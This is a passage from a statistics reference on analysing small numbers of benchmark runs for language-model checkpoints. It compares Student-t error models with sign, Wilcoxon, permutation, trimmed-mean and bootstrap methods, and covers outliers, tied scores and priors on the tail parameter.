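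Gagnon and Hayashi prove that the whole posterior approaches its partially rejecting limit under a stricter condition. The number of ordinary observations must be at least the larger of n/2 + p − ½ and kν + p + 2, where p is the number of regression coefficients and k the number of outliers. The prior must also stay below a constant multiple of 1 or 1/σ, whichever is larger, as the usual uninformative priors do.

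Matched differences have one coefficient, so p = 1. With one outlier, the condition requires at least 7 ordinary runs (8 in all) at ν = 4 and 4 ordinary runs (5 in all) at ν = 1. Each further outlier requires five more runs at ν = 4 and two more at ν = 1. The guarantee covers posterior medians and intervals, while posterior means require one additional ordinary run.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an evaluator who doesn't meet it has no guarantee, but the model may still work. For example, at ν = 4 the maximum-likelihood fit still works with one remote outlier among six or seven runs because the divisor n − 5 is positive, though the error bars will be wide. A prior that makes very large scales improbable would also help, because it counteracts the factor σ^ν.

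### When too many differences are identical

The fitted scale can also collapse to zero. *Cases where estimation behaves strangely or badly* (2012), a set of MIT course notes, states that this happens when at least a fraction ν/(ν+1) of the values are identical, and that the fitted centre then equals the repeated value. The threshold is 80% for ν = 4 and 50% for the Cauchy.

Ties are common when a checkpoint is nearly deterministic. Suppose a 100-question benchmark gives differences of 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1 points. The t-test gives a mean of 0.6, a standard error of 0.4 and t = 1.5, which is far from significant. The Student-t fit with ν = 4 gives a centre of 1 and a standard error of zero, although four equal differences are only some evidence of an improvement. The standard error is zero because the density assumes a continuous measurement, for which exact ties imply unlimited precision. An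 evaluator with scores this coarse should analyse the individual questions, or at least use a prior that keeps σ from falling below the size of one question.

### The price when nothing goes wrong

If the differences are in fact Gaussian, the ordinary mean is the most precise estimate of the centre, so reweighting loses some precision. Gagnon and Hayashi report that ν = 4 raises the variance by around 10% in large samples (evaluating their formula exactly gives 12%). An evaluator would therefore need about 56 runs to match the precision of the ordinary mean with 50. This increase shrinks towards zero as ν grows, but the breakdown point also falls. Gagnon and Hayashi conclude that values around 4 are generally suitable.

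Gaussian data also affect the standard errors. When a Student-t model with ν = 4 is fitted to such data, σ settles at about 0.83 of the standard deviation. The expected-information formula, which assumes that the Student-t model is correct, then gives a standard error about 7% too small, however many runs there are. A nominal 95% interval would contain the true centre about 93% of the time. This error is minor, but unlike the t-test's error on symmetric heavy-tailed data, it makes false claims more likely.

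### Two peaks in the Cauchy likelihood

Since the Cauchy distribution has the highest breakdown point of the cases above, it may look like the safest choice. However, its likelihood can have several peaks. Dharmadhikari and Joag-Dev (1985), in *Examples of Nonunique Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, show this with only two observations and a scale fixed at 1. Let m be their midpoint and Δ half the distance between them. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives the solutions

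μ = m and μ = m ± √(Δ² − 1)

The last two exist only when Δ is greater than 1, and they are then the peaks, with the midpoint at the bottom of the dip between them. For observations at −3 and 3, Δ is 3 and the peaks are at ±√8, or about ±2.83. The likelihood there is 100/36 ≈ 2.8 times as high as at zero. A Gaussian likelihood would have its only peak at zero. The Cauchy fit treats one of the two observations as an outlier, but the data can't show which one.

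More data reduce the problem but don't remove it if the scale stays fixed. The University of Toronto course notes *The Newton-Raphson algorithm* cite a result that the number of extra peaks in large Cauchy samples is approximately Poisson with mean 1/π, so about 27% of samples have more than one peak. An algorithm that starts in the wrong place can stop at a minor peak or fail to converge. In the notes' simulation of 1,000 samples of 100 values each, the algorithm reached the right answer only 524 times when it started from the sample mean. The median is a much better starting point.

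For the eight differences, a Cauchy model with σ fixed at 0.3 also has a small second peak at about −5.9, next to the outlier. A fit started at that peak would stay there.

Estimating the scale together with the centre nearly always gives the likelihood a single peak. According to MIT, the joint fit is unique for every ν above 1. It is also unique for the Cauchy, except when half the sample's values are at one point and half at another, as in any sample of two different observations. An evaluator who uses ν = 4 and fits the scale therefore need not worry about rival peaks. Plotting the likelihood before reporting a single number is worthwhile with a Cauchy model or with a scale carried over from earlier experiments.

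### Models that reject outliers completely

Statisticians have designed error distributions with even heavier tails, so that a remote outlier leaves no trace at all. Gagnon and Desgagné (2026), in *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers*, discuss the log-Pareto-tailed normal. It is identical to a Gaussian in the middle, and its tails are proportional to

(1/|z|) × (1/log|z|)^λ, with λ greater than 1

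Student-t tails fall as |z|^(−(ν+1)), which produces the factor σ^ν. A tail that falls as 1/|z| corresponds to ν = 0, so the factor becomes σ⁰ = 1 and has no effect. A density with exactly that tail would have infinite total area, and the logarithm makes the area finite.

Another option is Tukey's biweight, which gives zero weight to any value beyond a fixed distance, commonly 4.685 scale units. Its implied density never falls below a fixed level in the tails, so it doesn't correspond to any probability distribution. A Bayesian therefore can't use it in the ordinary way, though Gagnon and Desgagné propose a generalised version that makes Bayesian use possible.

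The log-Pareto model rejects an outlier completely only in the limit, as the outlier moves away from the other data, and it may have to be very distant before its influence is small. Gagnon and Desgagné fitted a line to data on how quickly rats crossed a box after different numbers of electric shocks. Several points were moderate outliers. The Gaussian model gave a slope of −0.61, and the generalised biweight model gave −0.41, close to the Gaussian slope without the outliers. The outliers still had considerable influence on the log-Pareto line. Student-t models with ν near 1 came close to the biweight result, which Gagnon and Desgagné had not expected because Student-t tails are lighter than log-Pareto tails. They attribute the result to the shape of the density nearer the centre, which is flatter for a Student-t with small ν.

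In the eight-run example, rejecting the extreme run completely would reduce the standard error from roughly 0.18 to 0.12, the value from the other seven runs. If the logs show that a server failed, the evaluator can exclude the run and doesn't need a special distribution. If the cause is unknown, the wider interval is probably more appropriate, because one strange run in eight is a reason to be less sure about the next run.

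## How should the tail weight be set when there are only a few runs?

With ten runs or fewer, an evaluator should usually choose the tail parameter ν before seeing the scores, and a value near 4 is a reasonable default. So few runs give little information about ν, and an estimate mostly reflects the prior. Estimating ν is also risky when benchmark scores are coarse, because tied scores can make the fitted scale shrink to zero. The evaluator could instead average Gaussian and Student-t models, weighting each by how well it predicted the data, but this also needs a prior on ν.

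### How much the choice matters

The table shows Student-t fits to the eight differences that end with −6.0, using different fixed values of ν.

| ν | Centre | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cauchy) | 1.07 | 0.13 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 0.15 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 0.18 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 1.3 |
| Gaussian (t-test) | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.22 |

Any ν from 1 to 4 leads to the same conclusion. At ν = 10 the improvement is no longer detectable, because one outlier in eight runs is above the breakdown point of 1/11. The evaluator therefore needs to keep ν small, but its exact value isn't important.

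Lange, Little and Taylor recommended estimating ν in large samples and fixing it in small ones. Simulations by Ng and colleagues partly support this advice. They used a regression with 21 observations, four coefficients and errors drawn from a Student-t distribution with ν = 2. Fixing ν at 3 gave the most accurate coefficients, slightly better than fixing it at the true value. When the errors were a mixture of Gaussians, the best fixed value fell as the share of contaminated errors rose.

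Ng and colleagues nevertheless favour estimating ν, using a likelihood corrected for uncertainty in the coefficients and scale. In most of their settings, including one with only 20 observations, this gave coefficient errors close to those from the best fixed value of ν. But they did not measure whether intervals had the right coverage, and five or eight runs are far fewer than 20.

### Kruschke's model

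The best-known method for estimating ν comes from Kruschke (2013), in *Bayesian estimation supersedes the t test*. It compares two independent groups, such as the runs of an older and a newer checkpoint. Each group has its own centre and scale, and both share one ν:

older scores ~ Student-t(ν, μ₁, σ₁)

newer scores ~ Student-t(ν, μ₂, σ₂)

The centres have very wide Gaussian priors. The scales have uniform priors from 0.001 to 1,000 times the pooled standard deviation, and ν − 1 has an exponential prior with mean 29. The fit gives a posterior distribution for μ₂ − μ₁, which the evaluator can use to calculate an interval or the probability of an improvement. Publishable Stuff (2014), a statistics blog, describes a one-sample version with a single centre and scale, which suits matched differences.

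Placing the prior on ν − 1 keeps ν away from zero. Kruschke chose the mean of 29 to balance nearly Gaussian distributions, with ν above 30, against heavy-tailed ones. The prior has a median of 21 and puts 37% probability on ν above 30 but only 13% on ν below 5.

*Bayesian Estimation Supersedes the T-Test* (Wiecki and Fonnesbeck, 2015) applies the Student-t model to Kruschke's fictitious trial of a drug meant to raise IQ. The scores of the 47 people who took the drug include 82, 123 and 124, while most of the others are close to 100. An unequal-variance t-test gives a difference of 1.56 points, with a 95% interval from −0.36 to 3.48. The Student-t model gives a smaller difference of 1.00 points, a narrower interval from 0.20 to 1.92, and a 99.4% probability that the drug group has the higher centre.

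Wiecki and Fonnesbeck criticise the original prior on the scales because it gives a lot of weight to impossible values. They use a uniform prior from 1 to 10 IQ points instead, though they say the change makes little difference in this example. The data from 89 people outweigh most reasonable priors, but an evaluator with only five runs can't rely on that.

### Why a few runs barely change the prior on ν

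We can measure how strongly the data constrain ν by fitting the centre and scale separately for each value of ν and comparing the maximum likelihoods. The table gives these likelihoods relative to the Gaussian for three earlier examples: the five original differences, the same five with 2.3 replaced by −6.0, and the eight differences that include −6.0.

| ν | Five, no outlier | Five, one outlier | Eight, one outlier |
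|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 24 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 9.4 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.9 | 126 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Gaussian | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The five clean differences favour a Gaussian over ν = 4 by a factor of 1.5, which is hardly any evidence. A Bayesian fit shrinks the gap further because it averages over the centre and scale instead of using their best values. With two differences and the usual uninformative priors (flat for μ, 1/σ for σ), averaging the likelihood over μ and σ gives 1/(2|x₁ − x₂|) for every ν, so the posterior for ν equals the prior.

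An extreme run provides information about the tail weight, but five runs may still be too few to determine it. In the middle column, the data favour ν = 1 over a Gaussian by 24 to 1, but Kruschke's prior favours ν above 10 over ν below 2 by about 22 to 1, so the two nearly cancel. The posterior is split between a model that gives the outlier little weight and one that treats it as ordinary noise, and the interval for the centre stays wide. With eight runs and the same outlier, the evidence for heavy tails is much stronger than the prior against them.

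Maximum likelihood needs no prior on ν, but it can be unreliable in small samples. If the sample kurtosis (the average fourth power of the standardized differences) is below 3, the likelihood rises as ν approaches the Gaussian limit. The kurtosis can be at most 2.33 for four differences and 3.25 for five. With four runs, an algorithm that starts at a large ν can therefore converge to a Gaussian fit even if one run is a gross outlier.

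A larger sample doesn't always make the estimate of ν reliable. With 300 observations, one coefficient and a true ν of 2, Ng and colleagues found a typical error of about 0.35, which is good enough for most purposes. But with 100 observations and 40 coefficients, about a quarter of the estimates from their corrected likelihood were above 10, even though the software reported success. Comparing two checkpoints requires only one coefficient, so the likely problem there is too few runs.

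### The search for a neutral prior

Statisticians have looked for a prior on ν that favours no particular value but have not agreed on one, according to Vallejos and Steel's *On posterior propriety for the Student-t linear regression model under Jeffreys priors* (2013). One candidate came from the Jeffreys rule, which derives a prior from the information that the model's data would carry about its parameters. Several published analyses had used this prior before Vallejos and Steel proved that it never gives a valid posterior, because the total probability is infinite.

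Vallejos and Steel recommend a variant that treats the regression coefficients separately and gives a valid posterior. In earlier simulations with the faulty prior, 95% intervals for ν had very poor coverage at 30 observations, and they suggest that the lack of a valid posterior may be the cause. The software still produced intervals, so a plausible-looking result doesn't prove that the posterior exists.

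### Tied scores and the unbounded likelihood

Ties cause a similar failure. *Multivariate Student-t Regression Models* (Fernández and Steel, 1997 working paper; published in *Biometrika*, 1999) showed that the Student-t likelihood has no maximum when ν is free to approach zero.

Suppose m of n differences are exactly equal. Put μ at their common value and let σ shrink towards zero. Each tied difference has a density proportional to 1/σ. Every other difference becomes a remote outlier, whose density is proportional to σ^ν, as in the previous section. The likelihood is therefore proportional to

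σ^(−m) × σ^((n−m)ν) = σ^((n−m)ν − m)

If the exponent is negative, the likelihood grows without limit as σ shrinks. This happens when

ν < m / (n − m)

For a fixed ν, this is the same limit as the tied share of ν/(ν+1) given earlier. When ν is free, even m = 1 causes trouble, so every data set has an infinite peak somewhere below ν = 1/(n − 1). Without ties, this region contains only extremely heavy tails, and a lower bound on ν easily excludes it. Ties extend it to values that an evaluator might well use:

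| Equal differences (m) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded below, n = 5 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Unbounded below, n = 8 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 1 |

Ties are likely because benchmark scores move in steps of one question. On a 30-question test, each question is worth 3.3 points. If each run's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 questions, or 5 points, at least two of five independent differences will be equal about 80% of the time, and at least three about 16% of the time. Ties are less likely on larger benchmarks, but with 500 tasks and a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, five differences still include a tie about a quarter of the time.

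For example, suppose the newer checkpoint answers 1, 1, 1, 0 and 2 more questions correctly than the older one in five runs of 30 questions. The differences are 3.3, 3.3, 3.3, 0 and 6.7 percentage points. A t-test gives a mean of 3.3 with a standard error of 1.05, and a Student-t fit with ν = 4 gives the same centre with a standard error of 0.88. A Cauchy fit gives a standard error of zero, because ν = 1 is below the limit of 1.5.

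### Keeping the scale away from zero

A high enough lower bound on ν prevents the collapse, but no single bound works for every sample. A bound of 1 works if fewer than half the differences are equal, and a bound of 2 works if fewer than two-thirds are. RDocumentation's *studentt* describes a default setting in the R package VGAM that keeps ν above 1, which would not be enough for the five differences above.

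A Bayesian fit is slightly more tolerant. As σ shrinks, the peak in the likelihood becomes about as narrow as σ, so averaging over μ adds one factor of σ. Fernandez and Steel (1998) prove in *On the Dangers of Modelling Through Continuous Distributions* that, with a flat prior on μ and a 1/σ prior on σ, the posterior exists only if ν is greater than (m − 1)/(n − m). They also point out that a new observation can make the posterior stop existing, which can happen if the new value equals an old one.

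A prior on σ can also prevent the collapse if it sets a floor on σ or if its density falls faster than any power of σ as σ approaches zero, as it does with an inverse-gamma prior on σ². Kruschke's uniform prior has a floor at one-thousandth of the pooled standard deviation, so the posterior exists, but that floor is too low for coarse scores. If four of five differences are 3.3 points and the fifth is zero, it would allow a scale of 0.0015 points, less than a two-thousandth of what one question is worth. A more sensible prior would make scales well below one question's worth of points improbable.

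Fernandez and Steel prefer to change the likelihood so that it reflects how precisely the data were recorded. A difference of 3.3 points on the 30-question test would stand for the range from 1.7 to 5.0, and the model would use the probability of that range instead of the density at 3.3. A probability can't be greater than 1, so the likelihood can't become infinite. In the example above, it would fall to zero as σ shrank, because the differences of 0 and 6.7 would become nearly impossible.

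Fernandez and Steel illustrate this with 49 daily returns on a British bank's shares, seven of which were zero. The limit on ν is (7 − 1)/(49 − 7) = 1/7, and their exponential prior with mean 10 allowed values below that, so the ordinary posterior did not exist. Using ranges solved the problem. Breaking the ties by adding tiny random amounts to the prices gave similar results, because the posterior put little weight on such small values of ν. But when they fixed ν below 1/7, the fit to the altered data depended almost entirely on the seven returns that had been zero.

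### Averaging Gaussian and Student-t models

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose between Gaussian and Student-t errors can use both. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Model-averaged Bayesian t tests*, compare two independent groups using eight models, which cover every combination of equal or different means, equal or unequal variances, and Gaussian or Student-t errors. Each model starts with a probability of 1/8.

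Every model also needs a marginal likelihood, which is the probability density of the data averaged over the model's prior for its parameters. The ratio of two marginal likelihoods is a Bayes factor. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable under one model as under the other. To compare two sets of models, Maier and colleagues use the inclusion Bayes factor:

inclusion Bayes factor = (posterior odds of an effect) / (prior odds of an effect)

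The odds of an effect are the total probability of the models with a difference divided by the total probability of those without one. The same formula can measure the evidence for unequal variances or for Student-t errors.

Matched differences have only one variance, so an adapted version would need four models: Gaussian and Student-t errors, each with and without an effect. Suppose the Gaussian models have marginal likelihoods of 0.3 with an effect and 1 without, and the Student-t models have 10 with an effect and 2 without (invented values, in arbitrary units). The Bayes factor for an effect is then 0.3 with Gaussian errors and 5 with Student-t errors. If all four models have equal prior probabilities, the inclusion Bayes factor is (0.3 + 10)/(1 + 2) = 3.4. This is close to the Student-t result because the Student-t models predicted the data better.

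Maier and colleagues use a prior for ν of 2 plus an exponential variable with mean 1. It puts 95% of the probability on ν below 5, compared with 13% under Kruschke's prior. They wanted the Student-t models to be clearly distinct from the Gaussian ones, so that comparing them would also test for outliers. The lower bound of 2 ensures that the variance exists.

They applied the method to two psychology experiments. One was a small study of why people punish unusually cooperative members of a group. The other had more than 1,500 participants and tested whether asking people about accuracy makes them share fewer false headlines. The table shows inclusion Bayes factors.

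| | Cooperation, Gaussian models | Cooperation, all eight | Headlines, Gaussian models | Headlines, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 39.5 | 51.2 | 0.419 | 0.036 |
| Unequal variances | 265.6 | 16.9 | 62.1 | 0.529 |
| Student-t errors | – | 1.16 | – | 1.4 × 10³⁸ |

In the cooperation study, Student-t models changed the main conclusion very little, but the evidence for unequal variances fell sharply because heavy tails could also explain some of the spread. The data barely changed the distribution of ν. Its prior had a median of 2.69 and a 95% range of 2.03 to 5.69, and its posterior had a median of 2.80 and a 95% interval of 2.05 to 5.92. Five or ten benchmark runs would probably change it even less.

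The headline study had enough data to show clearly that the tails were heavy. A t-test on it gave p = 0.044, which many researchers would report as an effect. The eight models together gave a Bayes factor of 0.036, or about 28 to 1 against a difference in means. But that figure also depends on the prior for the effect. With a narrower prior concentrated on small effects, the Bayes factor was 1.70 for the Gaussian models and 0.399 for all eight. Allowing for heavy tails still reversed the direction of the evidence, but the evidence was weak in both cases.

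### What the simulations measured

Maier and colleagues also simulated 1,000 experiments for each of 243 combinations of effect size, variance ratio, tail weight, total sample size (20, 50 or 100) and allocation between the groups. They divided each method's Bayes factor by the Bayes factor from the model that matched how the data were generated.

The detailed results are for unequal variances and errors with ν = 5. When there was a real difference, the Gaussian methods understated the evidence for it, by an amount that grew quickly with sample size. When there was none, their Bayes factor for a difference was too high. This is consistent with the t-test's low false-positive rate on symmetric data, because a Bayes factor can be too high and still favour no difference, as when the right model gives 0.2 and the Gaussian one gives 0.4.

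Averaging all eight models gave results centred on the right value and did little harm when the data were Gaussian. It still gave poor results in some samples, usually because a heavy-tailed distribution had happened to produce no extreme values. Estimates of the effect itself differed only modestly between methods. These simulations are favourable to averaging because the outliers came from Student-t distributions, which are among the models being averaged.

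Maier and colleagues acknowledge that real outliers may not fit any of the eight models. Student-t errors are symmetric, and they may not spread widely enough to describe a mixture of ordinary runs and rare failures. If crashes affect mainly one checkpoint, averaging only combines several wrong models. Even then, Maier and colleagues expect Student-t errors to improve on Gaussian ones, but they suggest considering rank tests too.

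With five to ten runs, averaging over the Gaussian and Student-t models accounts for uncertainty about whether the tails are heavy, which a single fixed ν does not. But that uncertainty comes mostly from the priors, including the equal weight given to Gaussian and Student-t errors. Reporting a fit with ν fixed at 4 alongside the Gaussian fit is simpler and shows readers directly how much the conclusion depends on the tails. If logs from many earlier runs are available, they are a better basis for choosing ν than the new runs alone.

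### Cauchy priors and Cauchy errors

The standard Bayesian t-test also uses a Cauchy distribution, but as a prior on the effect size δ (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation), so it doesn't protect against outliers among the runs. Maier and colleagues use a Cauchy prior with centre 0 and scale 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, which gives δ an even chance of being between −0.71 and 0.71 and allows it to be very large occasionally. A Cauchy model of the errors instead makes very large deviations common among individual runs.

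A Bayesian t-test with a Cauchy prior and Gaussian errors uses only the means, standard deviations and sample sizes, so an outlier affects it much as it affects an ordinary t-test. For the eight differences that end with −6.0, where t = 0.22, the one-sample version gives a Bayes factor of about 0.34, or roughly 3 to 1 in favour of no improvement. Changing the width of the prior would not make the test detect the improvement that the other seven runs show.

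None of the eight models has Cauchy errors, because the lower bound of 2 on ν excludes them. An evaluator who reports using "a Cauchy model" should therefore say whether the Cauchy distribution describes the effect or the errors.

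## Are Student-t claims of improvement better calibrated than those of other robust methods?

Student-t claims of improvement are not, in general, better calibrated than those of other robust methods. When outliers can fall on either side, a Student-t model is about as precise as the best of the other methods, but its error rates in small samples depend on the assumed shape of the data. Sign and rank tests guarantee their false-positive rates without assuming that shape, but they can't reach significance at the 5% level with five pairs of runs. The evidence comes from arithmetic, reinforcement learning and comparisons of models across questions or datasets.

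### How the other methods work

The sign test counts how many differences favour the newer checkpoint and ignores their sizes. If each checkpoint is equally likely to win a pair, the count behaves like the number of heads in n coin tosses.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses a little more information. It ranks the differences by absolute size, adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately, and checks whether the two sums are too unequal to be due to chance.

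A sign-flip permutation test uses the actual sizes of the differences. It gives the differences every possible combination of signs and finds the share of combinations whose total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, goes through all 2ⁿ combinations when there are at most 12 items. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), which compares outlier-detection models across datasets, prefers this test to the other two because it uses the sizes in full. This is useful when large differences are informative, but it also lets faulty ones distort the result.

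A trimmed mean drops the same number of values from each end and averages the remaining h values. To calculate its standard error, we replace each dropped value with the nearest kept value, add up the squared deviations of the resulting n values from their mean, divide by h(h − 1) and take the square root. The ratio of the trimmed mean to this standard error approximately follows Student's t distribution with h − 1 degrees of freedom.

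The percentile bootstrap draws n differences from the sample with replacement, records their mean, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the means.

| Method | What it estimates | What it assumes about the differences | Fewest pairs for a two-sided 5% result |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | Mean | Gaussian, or a symmetric scale mixture | 2 |
| Sign test | Median | Independent | 6 |
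| Wilcoxon | Centre of symmetry | Independent and symmetric | 6 |
| Sign-flip test | Mean | Independent and symmetric | 6 |
| Trimmed mean, one value from each end | Mean of the middle values | Nearly Gaussian in the middle | 4 |
| Bootstrap | Mean | The sample resembles the population | No fixed minimum |
| Student-t model | Centre | Student-t | No exact rule |

The symmetry assumption is easy to overlook. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) states it explicitly for the paired permutation test. A skewed distribution can also have a median of zero, but evaluma's software tutorial, *Evaluating a Benchmark from a Bayesian Perspective*, treats Wilcoxon's assumption of symmetry around zero as equivalent to a median of zero.

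Suppose two checkpoints perform equally well in ordinary runs, but the newer one crashes in 5% of pairs. With eight pairs, a Wilcoxon test at the nominal 5% level gives a significant result about 4% of the time. With 100 pairs, the rate is about 13%, because the crashes get the highest ranks and all count against the newer checkpoint. The newer checkpoint is worse on average, so a significant result is an error only if the claim is about ordinary runs.

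### Why five pairs are too few for signs and ranks

If the differences are symmetric around zero, all 2ⁿ combinations of signs are equally likely. The most extreme result is complete agreement, and a two-sided test has to count agreement in either direction. The smallest possible p-value is therefore

2 / 2ⁿ

The smallest two-sided p-value that the sign, Wilcoxon and sign-flip tests can give is 2/32 = 0.0625 for five pairs and 2/64 = 0.031 for six. In the first example in this reference, all five differences were positive and the t-test gave p = 0.005, but each of these three tests would give 0.0625. A one-sided version of these tests could reach 1/32 = 0.031 if the evaluator had chosen the direction in advance.

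No test can avoid this limit without assuming more than symmetry. Suppose the sizes of the five differences are fixed and only their signs are random, which gives 32 equally likely combinations. A test that treats the two checkpoints alike must either never reject or reject for at least two of these combinations, a false positive rate of at least 6.25%. The t-test and the Student-t model can find a clear improvement in five pairs only because they assume a particular shape for the distribution of the differences.

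*Information Limits of Replay-Free Recurrent State Migration* (2026) compares two ways of carrying over a model's internal state in five language models trained from different seeds. One method had lower error for three seeds and higher error for two. Neither the t-test (p = 0.475) nor the sign-flip test (p = 0.75) found a clear difference, but the sign-flip test could not have found one even if all five seeds had favored the same method. In a separate comparison in the same paper, a single seed contributed 95.7% of one method's summed error, and outliers like this make the choice of test matter.

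Some evaluators use rank tests on too few scores to reach significance. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), a comparison of misinformation classifiers, applies a paired Wilcoxon test to five scores, one per cross-validation fold. Its permutation test on all 900 individual predictions has much more power but measures variation between the classified comments. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), an evaluation framework, recommends Wilcoxon for continuous non-Gaussian scores at any sample size. An evaluator who follows that advice with five runs can't get a significant two-sided result.

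### Seven results for the same eight differences

The table gives each method's result for the eight differences used earlier (1.2, 0.8, 1.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 0.7 and −6.0 points). The rank and sign methods can't produce exactly 95% intervals from eight values, so their actual coverage is in brackets.

| Method | Estimate | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | 0.20 | 0.83 | −1.9 to 2.3 |
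| Sign-flip test | 0.20 | 0.94 | −2.4 to 1.3 (95.3%) |
| Bootstrap | 0.20 | – | about −1.6 to 1.2 |
| Wilcoxon | 1.00 | 0.20 | −2.55 to 1.35 (96.1%) |
| Sign test | 1.00 | 0.07 | −6.0 to 1.5 (99.2%) |
| Trimmed mean | 1.02 | 0.0008 | 0.65 to 1.38 |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | 1.06 | – | 0.63 to 1.50 |

The methods disagree because they give the −6.0 different amounts of influence. The sign test uses only its sign, which counts as one of eight. If positive and negative signs were equally likely, the probability that at least seven of the eight agree would be 2 × (1 + 8)/256 = 0.07.

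In the Wilcoxon test, the −6.0 has the highest rank, 8, so the negative rank sum is 8 out of a total of 36. Of the 256 sign combinations, 25 give a negative rank sum of 8 or less, so p = 2 × 25/256 = 0.20. The result would be the same for −1.6 or −100, because the rank would still be 8. If the negative value were −0.6, its rank would be 1 and p would fall to 0.016.

The sign-flip test uses the full 6.0 out of a total size of 13.6. The observed sum is 1.6, and 240 of the 256 sign combinations give a sum at least that far from zero.

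Trimming removes the −6.0 and the 1.5. The other six values have a mean of 1.02 and a standard error of 0.14, so t is about 7.2 on 5 degrees of freedom. But removing one value from each end protects against only one outlier per side. If a second −6.0 replaced the 0.7, the trimmed mean would drop to −0.1. Trimming two values from each end would still give a mean of 1.0, with t = 6.8 on 3 degrees of freedom.

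If the eighth difference were +100, in the same direction as the others, the t-test would give t = 1.09, which is far from significant. The sign, Wilcoxon and sign-flip tests would each give p = 2/256 = 0.008, because all eight signs agree. For a fixed set of sizes, t and the sum of the differences put the sign combinations in the same order, so the sign-flip test is a t-test whose cut-off adapts to the sizes. An outlier in this direction therefore can't hide an improvement from it.

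### Calibrating a Student-t fit with sign flips

The Student-t fit gives a centre 5.8 times its standard error, but there is no exact table for converting this ratio to a p-value with eight runs. We can get an exact p-value by using the ratio instead of the sum in a sign-flip test. This test is valid for any statistic as long as the differences are symmetric around zero when the checkpoints are equal.

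Only one other combination with a positive centre gives a ratio of 5.8 or more. It has all eight signs positive and a ratio of 6.1. Flipping the sign of any of the seven ordinary differences makes the fit much less certain. For example, flipping the 0.7 gives a ratio below 4 even if the outlier is positive. Counting the mirror images, 4 of the 256 combinations are at least as extreme as the observed one, so p = 4/256 = 0.016.

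This calibration keeps most of the Student-t model's advantage, since it still finds the improvement that the t-test misses. It also controls false positives without assuming a Student-t distribution. The trimmed t-statistic, calibrated the same way, gives p = 8/256 = 0.031, compared with 0.0008 from the table. Neither calibrated version can reach significance with five pairs.

### Tests on reinforcement-learning runs

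Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, had to work with few, noisy runs before language-model evaluators did. Colas and colleagues compared six tests for unpaired samples, using simulated distributions and 192 real training runs of each of two algorithms, SAC and TD3, on a simulated running task. To measure false positives, they gave two distributions the same mean or median, drew samples from them 1,000 times and counted how often each test detected a difference.

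The table gives some of their power results, from 10,000 repetitions with a true difference of one standard deviation. The Mann–Whitney test is the unpaired counterpart of Wilcoxon's.

| Distribution, runs per algorithm | t-test | Mann–Whitney | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 5 | 28% | 21% | 46% |
| Gaussian, 10 | 56% | 51% | 65% |
| Gaussian, 20 | 87% | 86% | 89% |
| Log-normal, 5 | 43% | 38% | 58% |
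| Log-normal, 10 | 66% | 77% | 73% |
| Log-normal, 20 | 88% | 98% | 90% |

With ten or more runs, the rank test loses little power on Gaussian data and is clearly more powerful on log-normal data, which have a long tail on one side. The bootstrap's high power with five runs is misleading because it also produces far too many false positives. Colas and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than 50 runs.

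The rank tests had very high false-positive rates when one distribution was skewed and the other was symmetric, and these rates rose with the number of runs. The cause is similar to that in the crash example above. Two distributions can have the same median even though values from one tend to rank higher. On the real SAC and TD3 runs, a t-test on the ranks gave only slightly too many false positives.

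Colas and colleagues also warn against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs, but this warning probably applies only to their implementation. With two runs per algorithm, there are six ways to divide the four scores, so the smallest valid two-sided p-value is 1/3 and a correct test cannot reject at 5%. Their test rejected about 30% of the time on Gaussian data with a modest true difference, which suggests that it left out the observed division when counting divisions at least as extreme as the observed one.

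*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default for most comparisons but acknowledges that it generally needs more data. A rough calculation supports this caution for small samples. The standard deviation of the resampled means is √((n − 1)/n) times the usual standard error, and a 95% bootstrap interval extends about 1.96 of these standard deviations each way. With five differences, the interval extends 1.75 standard errors each way, compared with 2.776 for the t-test. If the data are Gaussian, the bootstrap interval would cover the true mean about 85% of the time with five differences and about 89% with eight.

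Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, made the bootstrap work with fewer runs by pooling tasks. They recommend the interquartile mean, which is the average score after dropping the lowest and highest quarters of the scores from all runs and tasks combined. The bootstrap resamples runs within each task. They checked the coverage of the resulting intervals by drawing 10,000 small sets of runs from 200 runs of one algorithm on 26 Atari games. Coverage was good with about ten or more runs per game and too low with three. The intervals were much narrower than those for the median score across games.

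Ten runs on 26 games make 260 scores, so this result doesn't apply to ten runs on a single benchmark. The trimming also differs, because when games vary much more than runs do, the interquartile mean mostly removes scores from very easy and very hard games rather than outlier runs. A checkpoint that improved only on those games would appear not to have improved.

### Recent tests on language-model data

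The closest study for language models is *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026). It simulates evaluations of 15 to 100 questions, using pass-or-fail results, scores between 0 and 1, and five-point ratings. Some of the score distributions have many zeros, and some have two separate peaks. The study also draws small samples from large real benchmarks and treats each full benchmark's mean as the true value.

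Most bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly all of these settings. For paired pass-or-fail results, none reached its stated coverage, even with 100 questions. The smooth bootstrap held its coverage on the other two kinds of score but became too conservative as samples grew. For comparing two models on numeric scores, Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon test, with the sign test as a more conservative option.

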